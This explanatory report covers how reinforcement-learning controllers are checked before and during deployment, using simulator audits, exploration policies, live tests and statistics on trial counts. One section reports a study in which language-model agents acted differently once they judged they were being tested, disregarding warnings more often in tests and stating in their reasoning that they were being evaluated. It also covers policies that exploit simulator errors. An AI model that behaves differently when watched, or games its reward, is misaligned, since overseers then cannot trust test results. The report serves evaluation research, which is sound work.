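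Singh's audit shows how the gap can get into the simulator. The original system, the Robotic World Model, uses a neural network as its simulator and trains walking policies entirely on the motion the network predicts. Its release included one trained network and one 200-second recording of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, trained policies in the rebuilt simulators, and tested them in a hand-built physics model in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. To check the physics model, Singh first ran the original walking policy in it, and the policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

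The recording contained no falls. In the rebuilt simulators, which were trained on most of it, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but they fell in all 80 physics episodes. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, these simulators predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data, by Singh's measure, as those of the original walking policy.

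A conservatively set thermostat produces a similar log. If no inlet temperature has ever exceeded 27 °C, a simulator fitted to that log has no example of a breach or of the ten minutes before one. A controller trained in it may learn to use little cooling, because that costs less and appears harmless. The absence of breaches in simulation would then be almost no evidence of safety.

To test whether more data and better predictions would solve this, Singh took the released simulator, which did produce walking policies, and fine-tuned copies of it (continued training them) on data from the physics model. Singh then trained two policies in each copy and counted a policy as a failure if its walking score was below 0.15. Standing still scores 0.07, and the original authors' policy scores 0.94. If only one of the two policies failed, Singh trained a third, and a copy failed if most of its policies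 did.

| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 or 80 | 8 | 8 |
| One tenth of the original | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth of the original | 160 or 320 | 4 | 4 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies. Those 13 included the three copies with the smallest short-range errors. At 100 steps, only two of the 18 copies predicted better than the released simulator.

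Singh does not know why this happened. One possible reason is that prediction errors measured along recorded commands do not cover the states a policy reaches during training. The hall's operators will want to refit the simulator each month as servers are added and removed, and the refitted version may predict the last month more accurately but produce worse controllers. The refitted simulator therefore needs its own test, as does any controller trained in it.

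The audit has one author, and no independent group has repeated it. Singh used no hardware, so the "real" robot was also a simulation. The policies had little training, and even those from the released simulator fell in 37% of episodes in a later test. For the main ranking question, Singh fixed in advance a test of whether 100-step error ranks the simulators by how well their policies walk. The rank correlation was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.65, which is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. The results show that better short-range prediction did not ensure better policies in one family of simulators, but not that accuracy is irrelevant.

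A different check did better. Singh ran the original paper's walking policy inside each of the 19 simulators and recorded how well it followed its commands and how much the simulator's five predictors disagreed. Both measures ranked the simulators well, with correlations of about 0.8. The equivalent in the hall is to let the thermostat choose its settings from simulated temperatures and see whether it behaves as it does in the building. This takes little effort and is worth doing. But the ranking was a secondary result, all 19 simulators came from the same parent, and the check may measure little more than how far each copy had moved from it.

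### Penalties for uncertainty and a search for errors

The usual remedy for model exploitation is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several networks to predict the same thing, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. Five networks might predict inlet temperatures between 25.8 and 26.0 °C for a familiar cooling setting, but between 24.9 and 27.1 °C for an unusual one. The average prediction is about 26 °C in both cases, but the penalty lowers the reward for the unusual setting more, so the controller stays closer to conditions that the data cover.

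The follow-up to the Robotic World Model uses the disagreement among five predictors in this way. Singh found that this disagreement ranked the simulator's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but was a poor estimate of their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A hall controller could use such a number to choose between settings, but an engineer could not use it to calculate a safety margin in degrees.

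The size of the penalty also matters during training. When Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictors on the original recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every physics episode. In a simulator trained from scratch on 6 million transitions from the physics model, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end episodes immediately, and imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh traced part of the trouble with this simulator to two design mistakes in the audit, so the result may be little evidence about well-implemented pessimism. Still, an over-penalised hall controller would probably fail in a similar way, by running the cooling at full power all day, which would avoid breaches but save nothing.

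Even a well-chosen penalty can miss errors, because networks trained on the same log can all make the same wrong prediction, and there is no penalty where their predictions agree.

Dann and colleagues take the opposite approach and improve the simulator where a policy could exploit it. They call this policy-aware simulator learning and write the aim as:

minimise over simulators M̂, maximise over policies π: | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

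Here M is the real system and V_π is the value of policy π. An adversary looks for the policy on which the simulator and the real system differ most, and training then adjusts the simulator's parameters to reduce that difference. Searching every policy directly would be impractical, but Dann and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's one-step error, as measured by a separate network. The adversary can therefore train like any other learner, with this error as its reward instead of energy savings. The developer collects real data where the adversary finds errors and retrains the simulator.

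In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible performance. The test was a controlled two-dimensional problem, much simpler than a building. The method also needs real data from the conditions where the simulator is least accurate, which in the hall may be hot afternoons with little cooling. Someone has to permit that data collection before the improved simulator can support a request to go live.

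The method also uses the simulator's capacity only to model what affects the reward, so the simulator need not model random static on a background screen, for example. If the hall's operators later add a humidity limit to the reward, a simulator trained this way may be no use for predicting humidity.

### The option that the best policy never tries

A simulator can also underestimate the payoff of a good option. The resulting policy may pass in simulation and run live without trouble, but fail to learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock, a standard example in the theory of exploration. The example below uses their structure with invented payoffs.

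The lock has 20 steps and two buttons, A and B. Pressing A keeps the run on track. Pressing B takes it off the track for good and gives a guaranteed reward of 0.05. After 19 presses of A, the run reaches the last step. Pressing A there opens the lock one time in ten on the real system, giving a reward of 1, but never opens it in the simulator. The simulator matches the real system exactly in every other respect.

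In simulation, the best policy is to press B, which earns 0.05. On the real system, pressing A every time earns 0.1 on average. The policy from the simulator still earns 0.05 live, so an assessor who compares its simulated and live scores will find that they match exactly.

When the controller then learns on the real system, pressing a random button 20% of the time, it chooses A with probability 0.1 at each step. It reaches the last step with probability 0.1¹⁹, so in practice it never does. Pressing buttons entirely at random would get there more often, in one run in 524,288, but at one run a day that is about once every 1,400 years. The simulator made a single mistake, but following the learned policy keeps the controller from reaching the data that would correct it.

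The simulator can still help if the team uses it to train an exploration policy, one trained to reach many different situations instead of the highest score. One such policy would press A 19 times because that leads somewhere new. The simulator models those 19 steps correctly, so the policy also reaches the last step on the real system. After 29 such runs, there is a 95% chance that the lock has opened at least once, and an ordinary learning algorithm can learn from that success.

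Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can reduce the number of real runs needed from exponential to polynomial. The result is important in principle, but it can't be used to plan a trial. For the lock, the proof requires a transition error of at most 1/(8192H), or about 0.000006 for a run of H = 20 steps, which is far below the error in the invented example. The general guarantee requires a number of runs that grows with the sixteenth power of the length of a run. Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that the exploration policies must include some random actions, because without them two different real systems can produce the same data however long the policies run.

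The practical evidence comes from a task in which a real robot arm pushes a puck 75 mm wide to the edge of a table. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator with domain randomisation, varying the table's friction from run to run and adding noise to the observations so that the policy could not depend on one exact version of the simulator. The best simulated policy still failed on the real arm. When it continued to learn there, it failed in all six training runs. When 15 exploration policies collected the data instead, the same learning algorithm solved the task in all six runs.

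Varying the simulator's parameters helps when the real system lies within the range of variation, and direct transfer has worked on real machines, including the magnets of a tokamak, an experimental fusion device. But varying the parameters doesn't show that the real system is within that range. A team could simulate the hall with a thousand combinations of server load, airflow and sensor noise, and none would include a blocked floor vent if the model has no floor vents. In a simulated hammering task, Wagenmaker and colleagues placed the nail well outside the range used in training. Direct transfer then learned more slowly than exploration policies and ended with a much lower success rate, although both had trained with varied parameters.

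A simulator that is too poor to justify using its best policy may still be good enough to guide learning. But exploration policies deliberately seek out unusual conditions, which is a problem for the hall. Pushing a puck the wrong way wastes a few seconds, whereas reducing cooling at 26 °C might cause a breach, and neither the proof nor the six successful runs put any limit on that risk.

### When a language model takes a situation for a test

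For a language-model agent, the simulator is often a mock workplace with invented files, messages and software tools. The model may pick up signs that it is in a test and act differently than it would in real work. A cooling controller may also respond to features found only in simulation, such as readings without sensor noise, but it cannot infer what an examiner wants and adjust its behavior to match.

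*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, although many people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

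Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the research, says the models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the model. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones, the models' written reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated.

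The model's success seems to have depended more on what it thought the test was about than on whether it recognised a test. According to Infobae, the model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. That would make sense, since an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one has a reason to ignore it.

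These success rates show only an association, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A test with an obvious objective can therefore overstate a model's performance, and a confusing test can understate it, so an assessor cannot assume that the error is on the safe side. There is also no standard correction, because the gap was more than three times as large for one model as for another. The study matched test and real cases only approximately and covered only six models, all from one developer.

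OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A developer might reasonably use such a test to choose between two models without trusting either score as a failure rate.

OpenAI's main remedy is *deployment simulation*, in which the tester takes anonymised conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions before they saw any results from real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the tests covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed noticeably between versions,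 the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. When asked whether it was in a test, a model recognised the standard tests at least 98.9% of the time.

This is good evidence for predicting common failures of a fixed model. It is much weaker for rare failures, which past conversations may not contain, and also weaker for a model that is still training. OpenAI warns that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. A long reinforcement-learning run could plausibly cause a similar change partway through.

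If the new model writes only the next response, the user never reacts to it, which is the same weakness as in replaying the hall's log. For agents, OpenAI addresses this by using a second language model to simulate software tools' responses, so that each action has consequences. But inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, reintroducing cues that are largely absent when the test uses real conversations.

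## What each kind of live test adds

A live test replaces part of the simulator with the real system. In a shadow test, the controller gets real readings, but nobody carries out its proposals. In a frozen test, it controls the system with learning turned off. In a learning test, it controls the system while an algorithm keeps updating it. The possible harm grows in that order. A bad proposal in a shadow test does no harm, a bad frozen controller repeats its mistakes until someone stops it, and a controller that is still learning can develop new ones.

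### Watching without acting

During a shadow test in the server hall, the thermostat runs the cooling as usual. Every five minutes, the controller reads the live sensors and records the setting it would have chosen. These settings are never applied, so the test, like the replay of a log, doesn't expose the controller to the temperatures they would have caused. A month of sensible proposals is therefore almost no evidence about whether the controller would cause breaches if it ran the cooling.

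Unlike replay, a shadow test takes its readings through the equipment that will supply them in service. Engineers often tidy a log by filling gaps, smoothing noise and aligning clocks, but live readings can be late, missing or in the wrong units, and the controller has to respond on time. The atom-cooling controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling* chose a new setting every 27.3 microseconds, and its hardware needed about 7.3 microseconds of that to compute the choice. The detector also missed any light that arrived during the computation. The team built this delay into the simulator, so the controller learned to cope with it before going live. However, each simulated run began with a history of past readings, while in the laboratory the controller had to build up its history from nothing. The hall's controller would have the same problem if it relied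 on the last hour of readings and someone restarted it. A shadow test would reveal this at no risk.

Many controllers take their own last action as an input, as the atom-cooling controller does, so in a shadow test the tester must choose between entering the controller's last proposal and entering the setting actually applied. Suppose that at 14:00 the hall's controller proposes supply air at 22 °C, while the thermostat applies 20 °C. If the tester enters 22 °C as the last action at 14:05, it doesn't match the temperatures, which resulted from air at 20 °C. If the tester enters 20 °C, the inputs are consistent, but the controller always starts from the thermostat's last setting rather than its own. Entering the real setting is usually better, because each proposal then responds to a situation that actually occurred.

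The tester can also use the time to repeat the simulator check on fresh readings. This keeps the check up to date as the hall changes, though only for settings the thermostat uses.

A shadow test can mislead if the tester treats agreement with the thermostat as success. A controller that copied the thermostat exactly would agree every time and save nothing. Having an engineer review the largest disagreements is more useful. The test also becomes less reliable if operators can see the proposals and follow the ones they like. The temperatures then partly reflect the controller's choices, and unless someone records which proposals the operators followed, nobody can separate the controller's effects from the operators'.

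### Acting without learning

Once the controller acts, the tester can see whether the real system responds as the simulator predicted. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller is meant to make the plasma rotate at a chosen speed at each distance from its centre. Every 20 milliseconds, it adjusts the power and torque of particle beams, the flow of gas and a form of microwave heating.

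The team trained the controller inside 25 neural networks instead of a physics simulator. They had fitted these networks to about 18,000 past shots, each a single run of the machine with around four seconds of data. They compared 13 training methods in the same networks and chose the one with the smallest tracking error. Because the controllers were tested in the networks they were trained in, the comparison could not show how well the chosen method would work on the machine.

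In the live shot the paper presents, the controller took over after 1.5 seconds, and the target changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds. The rotation followed the targets but stayed a steady distance from them. After the second change, the rotation near the centre jumped. The team looked for the usual instabilities and found no clear sign of them. At about 5.2 seconds, the rotation moved back towards its target without any action by the controller. The microwave and beam equipment also had problems during the session.

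A likely cause of the steady gap is that the live controller's measurements came from a different source than its training data. The training data used rotation estimates from Zipfit, a program that produces smooth profiles, but only after a shot is over. The live controller needed estimates in real time, so it used RTCAKENN, whose estimates are noisier. Sonker and colleagues knew about this difference beforehand. They tried fitting a simulator to RTCAKENN data, but it learned poorly, so they added random noise to the controller's inputs during training instead.

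Afterwards, they reran the same pattern of targets in simulation with Zipfit estimates. The tracking was noticeably better, and they attribute the difference mainly to the estimates. That is plausible, but the rerun also left out equipment delays and used a model in place of the plasma, so it does not isolate the cause. A simple check would be to feed both kinds of estimate from the same past shots to the frozen controller and compare its actions. If the actions barely differ, something other than the estimates caused the improvement.

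In the hall, a steady gap could mean that the controller aims for 26 °C but holds 26.5 °C. The temperature would look stable, even though half the margin below 27 °C would be gone. A frozen test finds this kind of error quickly. However, one shot cannot show how often something worse would happen, and Sonker and colleagues had no established controller for the full rotation profile to compare with theirs.

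A frozen test can also distinguish controllers that perform similarly in simulation. As and colleagues trained two policies for a four-legged robot, one in 128 simulated variations of its surroundings and the other in 8,192. Both scored about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in 128 variations was less stable and earned much less reward.

A frozen test is usually used to evaluate the controller, but it can also be used to evaluate the simulator. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026) used it for both in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*. They wanted to adapt the stiffness, damping and resting angles of a motorised leg to each of three people with an above-knee amputation. Nobody can simulate how a particular person will adapt to a new leg, so the team recorded each participant walking for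 three minutes. Their simulator replays the recorded hip movement and, with small corrections, the recorded forces from the ground. It computes only what the artificial knee and ankle do.

For each participant, the researchers chose 25 controllers saved at different points in training, including early ones that scored poorly in simulation. They needed the poor ones to check whether the simulation could distinguish bad controllers from good ones, but this meant that people had to walk on bad controllers. One controller scored −33.7 on the leg, compared with −9.5 for the standard controller on the same participant (scores closer to zero are better).

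The simulated and real scores had correlations of 0.965, 0.963 and 0.997 for the three participants. Including poor controllers can raise these correlations. Suppose that five of the 25 controllers score about −30 both in simulation and on the leg. The other twenty score around −6, give or take 1.5, with no relation between their simulated and real scores. The correlation would still be about 0.98, although the simulator could not rank the good controllers at all. The correlation between ranks, which ignores the size of the gaps, would be only about 0.5. Le and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.98, so their simulator did more than separate good controllers from poor ones. For the three participants, the best controller on the leg ranked third, fifth and fourth in simulation, which is a good reason to test the top five live instead of only the first.

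The live test also checked whether people keep moving in much the same way whatever the leg does, which the simulator assumes by replaying the hip movement. Across the 25 controllers, thigh and foot angles varied by 2.7 to 6.5% of their normal range, while knee and ankle angles varied by 10.3 to 20.6%. The assumption therefore held fairly well, though only for walking on level ground at 0.8 metres per second. A frozen run in the hall could similarly check whether server load depends on the cooling.

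The best controllers scored 42 to 59% better than the standard one, but luck probably inflated their scores because the team picked each winner from 25 by its score on the leg and then reported that same score. Picking the best of many in simulation inflates scores in the same way. Each participant also tried the controllers one after another in a single session, so practice or tiredness may have affected some scores.

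A live test can also mislead if it counts only some of the runs. The atom-cooling team averaged 148 runs to measure how fast the controller removed energy, keeping only those in which the atom was still in the trap at the end. This makes sense for cooling speed, because a lost atom has no energy to measure. But a controller that cooled quickly and often lost the atom could still score well on this average, so the team measured survival separately. The equivalent mistake in the hall would be to report the energy saved only on days without a breach.

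The atom's survival also mattered because the detector mainly measures motion in one direction. A controller could reduce that motion while heating the atom in directions that nobody measures, and losing the atom was the sign that this had happened. The hall has no similar sign of harm from humidity or pump wear, so a frozen test will miss that harm unless someone measures it.

None of these tests shows what happens after an update. An autoscaler that did well while learning did badly as soon as testers froze it, so even a careful test of a frozen controller cannot replace a test of one that is still learning.

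### Learning on the real system

A live learning run shows how each updated policy behaves on the real system. In one study, As and colleagues examined what makes live learning work on three robots: an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows commands and a small race car that parks. Their starting policies solved all three tasks in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place.

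Their learner has two parts. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic predicts how much future reward an action will bring. A critic trained in simulation can be wrong about the real system from the first minute. If it overrates an action, the next update makes the actor choose that action more often. This takes the robot into situations that the data cover even less, where the critic is likely to make larger errors. As and colleagues call this a downward spiral. They estimate how far the critic's error distorts one update of the actor:

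distortion ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's initial error, and q is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update. M is the number of critic updates before the actor changes, β is the actor's learning rate (the size of its steps), and C measures how strongly the actor's update depends on the critic. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave about 12%. The formula is an approximation that holds only when the critic is already close to its best fit, so it is more useful for explaining the instability than for predicting it.

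Three common defaults did harm in the live runs.

| Common default | Result on the robots | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Update the actor every time the critic updates, with the same learning rate | Failed to improve any of the three | One actor update for every 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate |
| Start updating at once | Performance dropped on the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm learned anyway | Run the simulation-trained policy frozen for 5 to 20 episodes first |
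| Learn only from the current run's data | Slower learning on all three | Begin with half the data from earlier runs, then move gradually to new data only |

With these changes, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes of training. The results suggest that data from a frozen test in the hall can also be used to start off the learner, so the weeks spent on the test are not only a delay. The comparison is limited because people returned the robots to their starting positions after each episode and watched over their safety. Nobody can reset a hot server hall in a few seconds, and a failed grasp does much less harm than a breach.

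The atom-cooling team restarted the live learner from a random policy, although they already had a trained one, which would be unacceptable in the hall. They gave the learner about 6,000 steps of live data that the trained policy had collected. It reached 90% of its final reward in about 350 runs, against about 2,250 for learning from scratch in simulation. But the policy trained in simulation already earned about 93% of that final reward on the real apparatus, so after 350 runs the learner had probably still not caught up with the controller it was meant to improve on. The team lost little more than atoms and time, because they could load more atoms. It would be hard to justify an experiment that made a hall run worse than it did under its existing controller for 350 days.

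Le and colleagues also tested a learner on the prosthetic leg, first without training in simulation. It started from the standard controller and learned for up to 50 episodes of seven strides each. One participant's score fell from −6.2 to −10.2. Another's fell from −11.1 to −14.5, and discomfort ended the session at episode 35. The third participant's score fell from −4.7 to −6.5, then partly recovered.

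For safety, the team switched off exploration noise on the hardware in these sessions, so the leg always carried out the exact action the policy chose. The scores still fell, which shows that banning random actions does not make learning safe, because the updates alone can make a controller worse. The team also made ten updates per episode on the leg, compared with one in simulation, so that they could see a change within a short session. This may well have made the results worse.

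In a later session, each participant first tried the 25 frozen controllers while only the critic learned. Then the full learner ran for 25 more episodes, starting from a controller trained in simulation. Scores stayed above those of the standard controller but trended very slightly downward for all three people. Le and colleagues concluded that after training in simulation, further learning on the leg was unnecessary. A learning test can thus lead to a decision not to permit learning, at least for now. The comparison does not show which precaution helped, because the later session had both a better starting policy and a critic with 25 episodes of experience.

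An exposure cap limits how much damage such a run can do. For the hall, it might allow learning in one room, from 10:00 to 16:00 while an operator is present, with supply air within 1 °C of the temperature the thermostat would set. The thermostat might take over whenever an inlet reaches 26 °C. Because updates can do harm on their own, the cap should also limit how often the policy changes and by how much.

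The cap changes what the learner experiences and can teach it to rely on the thermostat. Suppose the controller lets an inlet reach 26 °C, and the thermostat takes over and cools the room before a breach occurs. If the reward penalises only breaches, running warm saves energy without incurring a penalty, so the learner may do it more often. The reward should therefore penalise each takeover, and the tester should count takeovers as well as breaches, because a good fallback can prevent the breaches a bad learner would otherwise cause.

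Even a successful run gives little evidence about actions outside the cap, since the learner has no live experience of them. It also covers only one history of updates. The same learner can develop differently from one run to the next, which is why As and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Ninety days of learning in one hall is still only one example of how the learning can go.

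### Storms, seasons and prices

Simulation can stage rare and dangerous events on demand, which a short live test cannot. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, used simulation this way for Ringkøbing Fjord, a basin on the Danish west coast that connects to the North Sea through 14 gates. Operators open and close the gates by hand, trying to keep the water between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference level while letting fish and boats through. Too much water floods property, and too little dries out nesting sites.

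Kristjansen and colleagues rule out learning on the real gates because a learner has to make bad decisions to find out that they are bad. Their learner trains instead in a digital twin, a simulation model of the fjord that uses the weather forecast. It needs about an hour to produce a new controller, and a new forecast arrives every six hours. If the system went into service, the gates could get a different controller four times a day. Someone would still have to permit those updates, even though the exploration happens only in simulation.

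The team tested it on three recorded three-day periods from 2018, with normal, low and high seas. In each of the two extreme periods, the sea stayed above or below the fjord's safe range for more than 24 hours. Waiting for such conditions could take months, and few people would want to try a new controller during a storm. The team ran each period 100 times in the twin.

The learned controllers kept the water within its range all the time, compared with 63 to 82% of the time for fixed rules based on the operators' guidelines. These percentages make the difference look larger than it was. In the normal period, the level under the fixed rules counted as unsafe more than a third of the time, although it fell at most about one millimetre below the limit. The fixed rules' largest error in any period was two centimetres. The twin treats the fjord as flat, although strong wind can make readings at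 different places differ by 70 centimetres. It also uses monthly average inflow from streams, which leaves out sudden downpours. The learner trained on the sea levels that actually occurred, with random errors of at most half a centimetre, instead of on real forecasts. A real three-day forecast is unlikely to be that accurate.

For storms, the twin is therefore useful for finding controllers worth a closer look, but it is weak evidence that the gates would be safe. The objection to learning on the gates does not rule out every live test. In a shadow test, the operators would still decide when to move the gates, as they do now, and the team could compare the twin's predictions with the real water level every ten minutes, including in strong wind.

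The season similarly limits a live test in the hall. Two weeks of frozen control in October would include no hot afternoons and perhaps no sensor faults. The operators can stage some faults live, for example by disconnecting one sensor while the thermostat is ready to take over. They can't stage a heatwave, and switching off a chiller during one would be reckless, so they need the simulator for those cases. The October test can check the simulator's predictions under the new controller's settings, but predictions that are accurate in mild weather may still be wrong in July.

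In the atom-cooling experiment, the chance of keeping the atom followed similar trends in the simulation and the laboratory when the laser frequency was near the one used in training. The results differed more when the team moved the frequency to the other side of the atom's resonance, probably because the simulator leaves out some of the atom's energy levels. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated and real results came from differently trained controllers, but it suggests that a match under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

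A live test can be justified much earlier in online pricing. Rawat, whose survey also covers pricing, explains that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes. Suppose a shop cuts an item from €20 to €18 whenever a rival runs a promotion. Its log shows 50 sales a day at €20 and 40 at €18, so a simulator fitted to the log would predict that lower prices reduce sales. But without the cut, the shop might have sold only 30 on those days, and replaying the log cannot reveal this if the log omits the rival's promotions.

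The shop could compare the two prices in a small live trial, choosing between them at random each day for a few hundred items. A wrong price would lose some revenue, but the shop could restore the old one within minutes, whereas flood damage to a house can't be undone so easily. Because the shop has no accurate simulator and little to lose, it is sensible to go straight from the log to a capped live trial. Like other short live tests, however, the trial can miss slow effects. Customers may gradually notice that prices change from day to day and start waiting for the lower one, and a two-week trial could end before they do.

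## How many live trials a decision needs

Any live test can go well by luck. The more trials a test includes, the less of its success luck could explain, but counting the trials is harder than it sounds.

### What counts as one trial

Each trial should start afresh, so that its result does not depend on the one before. Steps within a run do not meet this condition. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems of deployed learners, starts from the general case, in which each state and reward may depend on everything that came before. A trial in the server hall therefore lasts a day.

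What counts as one trial also depends on the claim. A day is enough when the claim is that the frozen version 12 seldom breaches. For a claim about continued learning, ninety days of nightly updates are only one trial, however many of those days are clean. A second trial would have to start from the same controller and run for its own ninety days.

### Sixty clean days

Suppose the frozen controller runs the hall for 60 days without a breach. How bad could it be and still have produced that record by luck? If it breaches with probability p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

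(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, p is 4.9%, so a controller with a higher breach rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the 60 days without a breach. But a controller that breaches on 4.9% of days would do so about 18 times a year. The record also cannot separate good controllers from mediocre ones, because a controller that breaches on 1% of days has a 55% chance of 60 days without a breach, and one that breaches on 3% still has a 16% chance.

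| Trials, all clean | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound once there are more than about 20. The hall needs 299 clean days, or about ten months, to lower the bound to 1%. Counting five-minute readings as trials would be a mistake, and would produce 299 clean ones in just over a day. One breach in 60 days raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. A plan that allows one breach needs 473 days to support the 1% claim.

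Teams often choose the number of live trials by convention. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, one prominent team chose 50 hardware trials per task "by fiat rather than derivation". Fifty trials may be plenty to tell a good robot policy from a poor one, but even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence).

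The top rows of the table are the ones that matter for a learner. If three separate learning runs all stay within their limits, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot learned to push a puck in six successful runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. Getting that upper limit below 10% takes 29 successful runs, which would occupy one hall for seven years at ninety days each. Nobody will do this, so permission for continued learning has to depend mostly on limiting the harm a bad run can do.

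### When the days are not alike

The calculation assumes that the days are independent and have the same breach rate, and that future days will be similar. Weather violates the first assumption. If hot and mild spells last about five days and the controller either copes with a whole spell or fails throughout it, 60 days contain only 12 independent trials, and the bound rises from 4.9% to 22%. Halls that share a city and a controller can also fail together, so running five halls for 60 days could provide little more evidence than running one, although 300 hall-days would be enough for the 1% claim if they were independent.

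Seasonal variation is a bigger problem. Suppose the hall has 40 hot days a year and the controller breaches on every one of them. It will breach on 11% of days overall, but a 60-day trial in October and November will record no breaches. The 4.9% bound from that trial then applies only to autumn days. To support a separate claim that a controller breaches on at most 1% of hot days would take 299 hot days without a breach, or more than seven years. The decision-maker can accept a weaker claim for hot days, keep the thermostat in charge on them, or rely on a simulator checked for accuracy in hot weather.

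Learning also violates the assumptions. If the controller changes every night, 60 days without a breach still bound its average breach rate over those days, but not the rate on day 61, when a new policy takes over. The system around the controller can also change. Gazi and colleagues point out that in digital health the relationships between actions and results, and even the variables themselves, can change within a few years.

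### Adding simulated trials to live ones

Live days are scarce and simulated ones are cheap, so a tester will want to combine them. Simply pooling them would let the simulator's errors swamp the live results. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by running some trials both ways. After each live day, the tester feeds that day's weather and server load into the simulator, runs the same frozen controller there, and scores both versions of the day. The average difference between the two scores corrects the simulator's average over many further days:

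estimate = average of further simulated scores + average of (live score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose each day gets a score between 0 and 1 for energy saved. Over 40 paired days, the live scores average 0.60 and the simulated ones 0.75, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.15 on average. A further 1,000 simulated days average 0.78. The corrected estimate of the live score is 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63. It is slightly above the live average because the 40 paired days were a little harder than usual, judging by their simulated scores.

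This correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large the bias is, provided the paired days and the further simulated days come from the same mix of conditions. But it can also add noise. With n pairs and N further simulations, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(live − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

If N is very large, the second term is close to zero. If live and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the first term is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The variance of the live average alone is σ²/n, so the simulations help only if ρ exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.59, the variance falls by 18%, as if the tester had run 49 live days instead of 40. At 0.2, it rises by 60%, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. In the example, N is only 1,000, so the second term reduces the 18% fall to 14%.

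A weighted version shrinks the simulated scores before using them. With the best weight and unlimited simulations, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², or 35% at a correlation of 0.59, and any nonzero correlation helps a little. But the tester must estimate the weight from the same few pairs. With 40 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.76, so the tester can't be sure that the true value is above 0.5. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

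### What the simulations saved on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the unweighted method to a robot arm that picks up objects. They call their system SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the further simulations, they took more than 2,000 other objects from an existing digital collection. A trial could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

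The team tested two policies, both trained on human demonstrations and then frozen. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested whether it could handle other objects. They tried each object in five positions and counted the average as one trial, so this policy's 60 paired trials took 300 attempts on the robot. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects.

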